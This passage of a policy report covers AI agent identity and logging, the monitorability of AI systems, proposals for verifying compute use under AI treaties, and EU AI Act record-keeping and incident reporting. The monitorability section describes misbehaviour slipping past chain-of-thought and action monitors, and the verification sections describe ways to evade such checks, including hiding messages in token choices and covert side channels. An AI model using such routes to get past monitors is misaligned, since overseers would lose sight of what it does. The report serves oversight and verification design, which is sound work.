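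Chan and colleagues would limit the detail in the records and the number of records each person can access. In Ana's case, a statistician might receive only the number of hotel bookings made by agents, and a researcher might receive logs without names. An investigator who wanted Ana's log would have to show a compelling need and might need approval from an independent adjudicator. Identifiers could be compulsory only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens, or only for large businesses. Users or their representatives could control the data through a trust.

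The paper calls for more research into whether its measures are feasible and how to reduce their harms, and does not recommend adopting any of them immediately. It suggests that voluntary standards would be a way to learn, although malicious users would ignore them. It notes that knowing about a harm does not give the people affected any power to stop it. This caution seems justified, since the paper contains no trial of the measures and no estimate of their cost. But companies have deployed agents without waiting for the research. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

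### What exists in 2026

Parts of an identity system now exist, but they do not yet fit together. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources, including technical standards, laws and industry reports, and found that the most mature technology proves which program is running. Under a standard called SPIFFE, an issuing service checks a program's properties and gives it a short-lived certificate. A bank could use the certificate to confirm that a request came from a particular deployer's software, but not to predict what the software will do next.

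Permission is harder to prove. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a program act on a person's behalf, works well when Ana authorises a single agent. If that agent passes the payment to a second agent, which passes it to a third, each should receive no more authority than the one before. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking such a chain, so the bank receiving the request would have no standard way to confirm that Ana's €600 limit still applied.

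The protocols that connect AI agents do not solve the problem of identifying them. The Model Context Protocol has added support for a newer version of OAuth but leaves identity outside its scope. Google's Agent2Agent protocol helps agents find each other and uses digital signatures to reveal tampering, but it relies on other standards for identity and permission. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is meant to combine existing standards, but its security sections were unfinished when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026. By then, NIST had published a concept paper without instructions for implementing it, and Singapore had issued a governance framework for agents in January.

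Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If ten agents use the same key and one deletes a database, the key alone won't show which one did it.

*TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry that would link each agent to an accountable owner, with one entry in a central database and another on a blockchain. People could look up an agent's identifier in the registry, but it would not help with unregistered agents.

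*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. By default, most did not disclose to users or third parties that they were AI, so even the mildest form of identifier is uncommon. The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers rather than tests of the agents, so some companies may do more than they publish. Nearly all of the agents depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which means a few companies could monitor a large share of agent activity. This makes Chan and colleagues' measures more practical, but it also makes their worries about concentrated power more serious.

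OpenTelemetry's unfinished naming rules are the closest thing to a common log format. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen were still calling for an industry-wide format for recording which model and tools an agent used and what data it accessed, with rules on who may see the records and for how long. They also think logging every step of every agent would cost too much, and recommend monitoring a loan-checking agent more closely than one that summarises meetings.

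Anthropic's live classifiers for detecting policy violations used to increase the compute needed to run a model by 23%, and now increase it by about 1%. The reduction came from two-stage screening, which runs the more intensive analysis only on traffic that a light check flags.

### When the records don't explain the behaviour

Better identifiers and logs help only if people can tell from them what an agent is doing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls this monitorability. Its *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, defines the term as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

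The same action can serve different purposes. An agent that opens a customer database might be correcting an address or preparing to steal the data, and the log entry would be the same either way.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts and a review of research. It identifies four places to look for evidence: an agent's actions, its messages to other agents, its chain of thought, and the model's internal activations. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working through a problem, and activations are the numbers it computes along the way. In Ana's example, the three services see only actions. The deployer may also see the chain of thought, but it can't see the activations if it rents the model.

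An agent's chain of thought is valuable because it may reveal why the agent took a step. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tested several ways of measuring this, found that monitors reading the chain of thought outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, acknowledges that some misbehaviour still goes unnoticed but recommends using the method alongside others.

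This signal could weaken as developers change how they build models. Future models might do more of their reasoning in activations and less in readable text, although the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether such designs would become dominant. Training could also make the text less informative. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) discusses process supervision, in which developers train a model on its reasoning steps as well as its answers. This might make the model safer but its chain of thought a worse guide to its behaviour, and developers might reasonably accept that trade-off.

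If the chain of thought became less useful, overseers would have to rely more on actions. The experts also disagreed about whether watching actions and blocking suspicious ones would prevent enough harm. Noam Kolt, one of Chan's co-authors, has broader doubts about monitoring. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), he argues that it may not work well for agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret, but he still wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible.

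In May, AISI judged that existing techniques largely worked well for current systems but depended on conditions that were likely to weaken. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that by December, many of the properties that make agents monitorable had weakened in AISI's pre-release tests of new models, some faster than the institute had expected.

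If an agent's chain of thought came to reveal less over time, a regulator might not notice from the logs alone, because every field could still be filled in and every identifier valid. AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. A rule requiring companies to keep agents' logs would therefore need to come with regular tests of whether monitors can still detect misbehaviour from those logs.

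## Proposals for a central facility that checks AI workloads

Overseers get usage figures, transponder messages and agent logs mostly through the companies they oversee. A domestic regulator can accept this because it can search a company's offices and fine it for lying. A government that signs a treaty with a rival has no such power over the rival's data centres, and it may suspect the rival of helping its own companies cheat. Researchers working on AI treaties have therefore looked for evidence that an operator cannot easily fake.

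### Why a treaty needs to know what the chips are running

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot confirm that others are doing the same. Finding a data centre does not show whether a state is complying, since the same building could be running a homework helper or training a banned model. Testing a country's public AI products would miss the systems it uses in secret, such as those for cyberattacks.

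Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare their large data centres and what they run there. A verifier would then have to establish four things: that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large hidden clusters of chips. An operator who wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so the scheme is only about as strong as that check.

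How much the verifier has to know about each workload depends on the rules. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives examples of rules the United States and China might agree on. Only approved models could run, even inside a company. Nobody could use AI for fraud or covert influence campaigns, and models would have to keep their reasoning readable. A verifier could tell little about compliance with such rules from the total computing power that went into a model, or from the split between training and inference. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, which is one run of input through the model. A chatbot makes roughly one for each token it writes.

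### One layer in a central data centre

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. If any layer is missing, the model produces nothing useful. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest exploiting this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Under their proposal, which they call speculative, a country would run a small but crucial part of its model, such as one layer, in a central data centre under international monitoring.

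Suppose a model has 80 layers and only the central facility holds layer 40. To generate each token, the operator's chips would compute layers 1 to 39, send the result to the facility, wait for the output of layer 40 and then compute layers 41 to 80. The facility would therefore detect every use of the model. Most of the chips would need no monitoring and could even be in secret locations.

This works only if the operator cannot run the model without the facility. Staff or the host government might steal the layer. The operator could also train a replacement on the layer's inputs and outputs, which it would see millions of times a day. If the operator had trained the model itself, it would once have held the original layer, and someone would have to confirm that it kept no copy. With a working substitute, the operator could run the model unmonitored, and the facility's only sign of this might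 be a drop in traffic.

The facility would also receive intermediate numbers instead of readable text, so Scher and Thiergart propose that operators send the inputs and outputs too. The facility would then rerun the whole model on a small fraction of requests to confirm that the text and the numbers match.

Scher and Thiergart do not estimate the traffic to and from the facility, but it would be heavy. OpenAI has reported processing 15 billion tokens a minute for its business customers. If the layer took in 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, that volume would amount to about 2 terabytes a second in each direction. Large models use more numbers per token, so their traffic would be heavier. Replies would also take longer. If each token needed a 20-millisecond round trip to the facility, a 1,000-token reply would be delayed by 20 seconds.

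In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of the idea as "medium" and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. They gave the same rating to a simpler plan, which is to keep the whole model in a few closely guarded data centres and monitor those. They consider this plan the most promising way to know about all inference. It leaves the operator no missing layer to imitate, but it requires security good enough to stop the operator's own government from taking a copy of the model.

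### Recording everything and checking a sample

Cankaya's system leaves the model with its operator and checks the network traffic for evidence. It is designed for the hardest case, in which two hostile states with the best hackers in the world suspect each other of cheating and spying. The steps below follow one chatbot request.

1. The request enters a group of servers through a monitored cable, and the reply leaves the same way. Guards, sensors and inspections are meant to ensure that the servers have no other connection to the outside.
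2. A network tap, a simple device that copies traffic, converts each batch of data into a hash. A hash is a short string calculated from data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
3. The hashes go to the verifier over an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator sees the same signal. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
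4. The operator stores the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which request.
5. At any later date, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed checking environment.
6. The operator supplies the traffic behind those hashes. It adds the model's weights and technical details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together.
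7. At least three small computer clusters examine the material separately. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, runs the model again and compares the new output with the recorded one. It then screens the work against the treaty's rules.
8. If the clusters agree, a short result goes to both sides.

The hashes commit the operator to its records. If the operator had run a banned model on Monday, it could not invent an innocent conversation on Friday to hide this, because the invented text would not match the hashes the verifier already held.

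The verifier receives the hashes, their arrival times and the results of the checks. The operator may also choose to provide rough labels, such as a note that a certain range of hashes is a file download. If a sample has no problems, the result can consist of only the hashes the verifier asked about. Prompts, replies, program code and model weights stay inside the site. The verifier could probably still estimate how busy a data centre was from the number of hashes.

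By default, the checking environment is inside the operator's own data centre, so only the verifier's collection of hashes and results is central. Cankaya also considers a shared facility for several data centres. There would be fewer places to guard against leaks, but the two sides would need a secure way to send confidential data to the facility. Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, with a small number of "trusted clusters" that the verifier supplies and runs while the operator controls what information leaves.

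### What a mismatch shows

An operator fails the check if it cannot produce the traffic behind a hash, or if the traffic it produces gives a different hash. The verifier then learns that the operator broke the agreement, but not what the missing record contained.

A recomputation that gives the wrong output is harder to interpret, because the operator may have run a different model from the one it declared or recorded the wrong software version, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree with one another, the cause may be sabotage or a fault in the checking equipment, so no result leaves the facility and the two sides investigate. Even when everything matches, the screening may find that an approved model did forbidden work. The result can then identify the relevant hashes without revealing the text.

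A treaty could fail if its members can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a technical fault or from cheating. The checks deter nobody if a cheat can blame every mismatch on a fault, and the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning about the second risk. Cankaya calls for tests to find the usual causes of false mismatches and for an agreed procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but doesn't specify the procedure. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, and then demand a temporary halt at the data centre or impose partial penalties.

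### Why the same input can give different outputs

Recomputation isn't simple, because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when the software has no random element. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen-3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different responses.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A chip's order of addition depends on its design, its software and how many other requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the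 model then generates every later token from different text.

Chatbots also choose tokens partly at random. The software gives each possible token a score, adds random noise and picks the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the same seed can generate the same noise. In Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' main method, the operator and the verifier share the seed, so if the operator is honest, only rounding can make their choices differ.

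The verifier feeds the operator's whole response through its own copy of the model. At each position it asks which token it would have chosen after the operator's text so far, so one early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. It then calculates

gap = (*s*ᵥ + *T* · *g*ᵥ) − (*s*ₒ + *T* · *g*ₒ)

where *s* is a token's score, *g* is its noise, and *T* is the "temperature", a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The subscript v marks the token the verifier would have chosen and o the one the operator reported. If they are the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose the verifier's total is 5.15 for "wet" and 5.10 for "rainy". An operator that reported "rainy" would have a gap of 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it reported "sunny", with a total of 2.00, the gap would be 3.15, and rounding would be an unlikely excuse. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages them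 over many tokens and compares the result with those of honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. When operators were honest, more than 98% of their tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The method could tell from 300 tokens of output whether an operator had secretly compressed the model to 4-bit numbers to save money, with an accuracy score above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). A milder form of compression, which affects only the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

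A variant, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression. The operator saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations as it runs, and the verifier compares it with its own. However, the fingerprints cannot show that the model wrote the text, because an operator could run text it wrote itself through the declared model and save valid fingerprints.

Both methods work less well when the two sides use different hardware. With one of the three models, Token-DiFR could reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the equipment matched, but not when the honest runs included several types of chip. A treaty verifier may not be able to match the equipment, because it may distrust the other side's chips.

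The tolerance for rounding could also let an operator hide a message in its choices between nearly equal tokens. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes recording the details that determine the order of addition, so that another machine could reproduce every digit, even on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, but the software is not yet efficient.

### How many workloads to check

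Running everything again would roughly double the computing bill, so all these schemes rely on samples. Suppose that an operator commits *m* violations and the verifier checks a randomly chosen fraction *q* of all workloads. Each violation escapes with probability 1 − *q*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *q*)^*m*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

| Violations | Chance of catching at least one if 0.1% are checked | If 1% are checked |
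|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Sampling suits a treaty because a violator wants to stay hidden and one detection is enough to expose it. An operator that commits 100 violations a day has about a 90% chance of going undetected on the first day, but only a 5% chance of going undetected for a month. Large projects also leave many records. A secret training run would consist of a huge number of steps, and the verifier would need to find only one.

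Checking a sample of workloads is much less likely to catch rare violations. If 0.1% of workloads were checked, a state that asked a banned model only 100 questions for help with a weapon would have a nine in ten chance of escaping detection. Baker and colleagues limit their main proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, though they concede that advanced AI may be dangerous on a smaller scale.

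Cankaya uses the same formula to estimate how many violations could go undetected. If *p* is the share of workloads that break the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding a violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When as few as 3,000 checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of workloads were violations, however many workloads there were. But at ChatGPT's 3 billion exchanges a day, 0.1% could still mean up to 3 million violations. Checking 0.1% of exchanges would mean recomputing 3 million a day. If one check in 100,000 gave a false mismatch, the two governments would have 30 disputes to settle every day.

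Both versions of the formula assume that a check always recognises a violation. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of 5,000 violations at a 0.1% sampling rate falls from 99.3% to 92%. Recomputation can establish which model ran, but not whether a request about a computer network was an attack or a security test. Cankaya would leave that judgement to screening software or AI inspectors, whose reliability against deliberate deception is unproven.

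### Trade secrets and distrusted chips

The checking environment has to handle some of the most valuable data in the industry, including model weights. Baker and colleagues compare three kinds of inspector. Fixed software tests expose the data least, but their designers have to anticipate every trick. Human inspectors can follow up a suspicion, but they remember what they see. An AI inspector could also follow up, and the operator could have the AI's memory wiped afterwards, though Baker and colleagues doubted in 2025 that such systems were reliable enough.

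Even a yes-or-no result can leak information. A rigged checking machine could deliberately report faults, passing one bit to its owner each time. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a maximum fault rate and investigate if faults exceed it.

Neither side can be sure that the other's chips do only what they are supposed to do. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the visible layout unchanged. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices, which could compare a warhead's radiation with an expected pattern and report whether they matched. Rerunning a large AI model takes far more complex hardware.

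Cankaya's proposal avoids the need for chips that both sides trust. Each side brings its own machines, and the machines' results have to match. Both sides need to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as glass fibre splitters and one-way links. Each side can also divide the work between a fast AI chip that it doesn't trust and a small, simple computer that it does. The fast chip receives the prompt and the model but never the output the operator claimed, so it can't copy the expected answer. The small computer then compares the chip's output with the claimed one.

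Preventing secret communication is harder. An operator might send data past the taps by radio or along the power cables. Cankaya thinks it realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. That limit would prevent large-scale secret use, but even one kilobit a second carries about 125 characters a second, which is more than enough for a conversation with a chatbot.

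Customers may also object, because the operator has to keep all the traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the verifier may ask for it. Hospitals and law firms with no-logging contracts would have to give up that protection, even if no inspector ever read their traffic.

### Undeclared chips and the six layers

A tap can't record work in a data centre the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers can now split one training run across many small sites. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location of a random sample of chips throughout the chips' lifetimes. Chips already sold would be hard to trace, and neither plan would cover open-weight models on private machines.

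Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Chips may be hackable, and replacing them is costly |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
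| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use or heat, and trusted machines recompute samples | Measurements are imprecise, so smaller violations can hide |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially, with protection and rewards | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another, as they already do | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

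Each layer would help make up for weaknesses in the others. An operator that wanted to tamper with a tap would need technicians, any of whom might disclose it. Large AI projects involve many people; OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that the risk of disclosure could become a weaker protection as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people need to know.

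The layers that depend on people are also the quickest to set up. Scher and Thiergart rated whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. The technical layers would take much longer. If current chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but precise measurements might require millions of these devices. Cankaya aims for a system that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet built the whole system to test these targets.

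### Prototypes in 2026

Parts of such a system exist. In May 2026, the research group FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety ran a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's account, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a recomputation prototype that overcomes the problem of varying outputs. Other participants had begun measuring the power use of AI chips to classify the chips' workloads. Security features in current chips were typically unsuitable for the largest models, and many of the approaches were not ready for large-scale use.

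Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the checking environment. They are a cryptographic method that lets an operator prove it ran a particular model without revealing the weights, so the verifier would never need a machine near the data. The proofs are still slow to generate. In a test that Cankaya cites, one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But the verifier needs proofs for only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out violations in more than 0.028% of requests with 95% confidence.

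*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system built on this principle for customers who suspect an AI company of substituting a cheaper model or overcharging. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, then asks the company to prove how it produced the replies. The system slowed the service by about 1%. But it assumes that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests, since cheating on fewer would save little money. A state with a secret weapons project has no reason to cheat so often, and the auditor's harmless questions would not reveal what the state was asking.

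Several parts of Cankaya's design are still missing. Nobody has built the tamper-resistant version of the filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and the arrangement of taps that check one another needs engineering tests and trial attacks. Cankaya published the paper as a draft partly so specialists would point out its mistakes.

### Who controls the facility

A facility with this much access could do harm even if it worked perfectly. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. The one-layer design carries the greatest danger of this kind, because whoever ran the central data centre could shut down a model everywhere by withholding the layer. A government might do so in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement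 action, which would reduce the risk but might delay an urgent shutdown.

Cankaya's taps only copy traffic, so the verifier could not use them to switch anything off. Cankaya counts it as an advantage that the verifier can search stored traffic again with better software, since a cheat cannot know what future software will detect. The risk is that a government could use the same ability to search years of conversations for political dissent. The checking computers could refuse to run any program unless both states had signed it, which would protect rival states from each other. This would protect a country's own citizens less if their government controlled the operator and the other state did not object.

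## The European Union: companies keep the logs and authorities ask for them

Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, companies keep their own records, monitor their own products and report serious harm. Authorities can then demand to see more. The EU has not built a live feed or a central monitoring facility. Most of the monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and policing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, repeats in its FAQ an estimate from the drafting of the Act that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

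The Act has no separate category for AI agents. Booking hotels is not one of the listed purposes, so the Act would not require Ana's travel agent to keep a log.

### What a hiring tool has to record

Suppose that in 2028 a company in Dublin sells a CV-screening tool to a supermarket chain in France. Under the Act, the Dublin company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The logging rules for hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027, so they would be in force.

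The Act's *Article 12*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result.

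The Dublin company can therefore choose its own fields. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, recommends logging each output with details about how the system produced it, and giving datasets and training runs identifiers so that engineers can reconstruct how they made the model. For each CV, the company might record the time, the tool's version, an applicant number, the score and the recruiter's decision. The company doesn't have to use OpenTelemetry's field names, so an authority investigating ten hiring tools might receive logs in ten different formats.

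Even a full log of this kind can miss what went wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from problems in how people and AI systems work together, such as unclear roles or poor oversight, and that logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture them. If a tired recruiter approved every ranking without reading a CV, the log would show a human decision each time.

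Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep whatever logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, such as data-protection law, sets a different period. The Dublin company will probably hold most of the logs if the tool runs on its servers, as will the chain if the tool runs on the chain's own machines.

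### From a logged fault to an authority's request

On 1 March 2028, the Dublin company releases an update that misreads gaps in employment. The tool starts giving low scores to people returning from parental leave, most of them women. No single log entry looks wrong, so someone has to compare many entries to find the problem.

Article 26 requires the chain to monitor the tool in use. Article 72 requires the Dublin company to carry out post-market monitoring, which means actively collecting and analysing data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from customers. The Dublin company is better placed to do this because it can compare the scores from all its customers. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems, according to *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules. For a hiring tool, those systems might include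 the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

On 1 May, a recruiter at the chain notices that hardly anyone returning from leave is getting an interview. If the chain has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the Dublin company and the authority. Discrimination can also be a "serious incident", because the definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

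*Article 73*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended Act, gives the deadlines for reporting such incidents. The Dublin company has to report as soon as it establishes that the tool probably caused the harm, and at most 15 days after it or, where applicable, the chain learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which might apply if the update had harmed applicants in several countries. The company can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. If it doesn't answer the chain within 24 hours, the chain has to report the incident itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, which summarises the Commission's draft guidance.

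The report goes to France's market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Meanwhile, the Dublin company must investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the tool in a way that could obscure the cause.

The authority can now request the logs under the Dublin company's control, and Article 21 entitles it to them if it gives reasons. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives it full access to the tool's documentation and its training and testing data, where appropriate through a software interface. This interface is the closest the Act comes to a direct connection between a company and an authority, but it covers data from the tool's development rather than its use. The authority can see the source code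 only if it needs the code to assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements and other tests have failed to settle the matter.

The authority could use the logs to compare the scores of similar applicants before and after 1 March. It could also submit invented CVs, because EU product law lets authorities obtain and test products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. France's equality body could obtain the relevant records through the authority.

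Under Article 78, the authority may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets and store the data securely, and must delete data it no longer needs. These limits would make it hard for an authority with no particular suspicion to justify a permanent feed of every hiring tool's logs.

If the recruiter noticed nothing until October, the six-month minimum would have passed, and both companies might have deleted their logs from March, including the ones that showed when the scores changed.

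### When the AI Office takes over

If OpenAI, for example, built the tool on one of its own models, the European Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

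The AI Office can order such a company to keep any data the office needs for an assessment, which would stop the company from deleting more logs. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the company resists, the office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

A national authority that suspects one of these companies can ask the AI Office to act. The office then has up to four months to decide. Companies have to keep logs for only six months, so the office would have little time to request them after that unless it had immediately ordered the company to preserve them.

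### Duties in force and duties postponed

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply six days later. The details below are current as of December 2026.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models; risk management and incident reports for the most powerful ones | In force since 2 August 2025; the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
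| The same duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Logging, keeping logs, handing them over and monitoring by deployers, for sensitive uses such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until the high-risk rules apply |

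The last row depends on how one reads the law. The Omnibus does not postpone Articles 72 to 78 by name, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But these articles deal largely with high-risk systems, and the Omnibus does postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and so late a deadline would make little sense if companies already had to have those plans.

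The delay is longer for systems already on sale. If the Dublin company lawfully sells one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Software companies update their products often, so many will probably lose this exemption, though they may dispute which changes are significant. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

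For now, a hiring tool in the EU does not have to produce the logs that Article 12 describes. An employer may keep logs anyway, to defend itself against a discrimination claim or to comply with other laws.

### A separate regime for general-purpose models

Models such as GPT and Claude have no single purpose, so the Act regulates them separately from the products built on them. Every provider must document its models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. These duties apply even if the developer releases the model's weights.

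A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Its safety and security chapter includes a measure on post-market monitoring, which the essay *OpenAI's Telemetry* proposed to satisfy with a regulator's endpoint. Companies that sign the chapter agree to gather information on a released model's capabilities, behaviour and effects, and to use it to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. If they run products on their own model, they have to monitor the model in those products too.

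The code suggests methods that companies can choose from, including collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Companies also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models. They send the AI Office the conclusions in a report on each model, and normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

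The code sets shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The AI Office receives the company's account of what happened, usually without the prompts and outputs involved.

Under Article 91, the office can also demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, through a software interface or the source code. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

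### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

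Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

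Judging by these descriptions, the AI Office asked companies to explain how they monitor their models. There is no sign that it asked for the logs themselves or for regular access to them. This is a sensible start, since officials need to know which records exist before they can request the right ones, but it tests a company's procedures rather than its models' behaviour.

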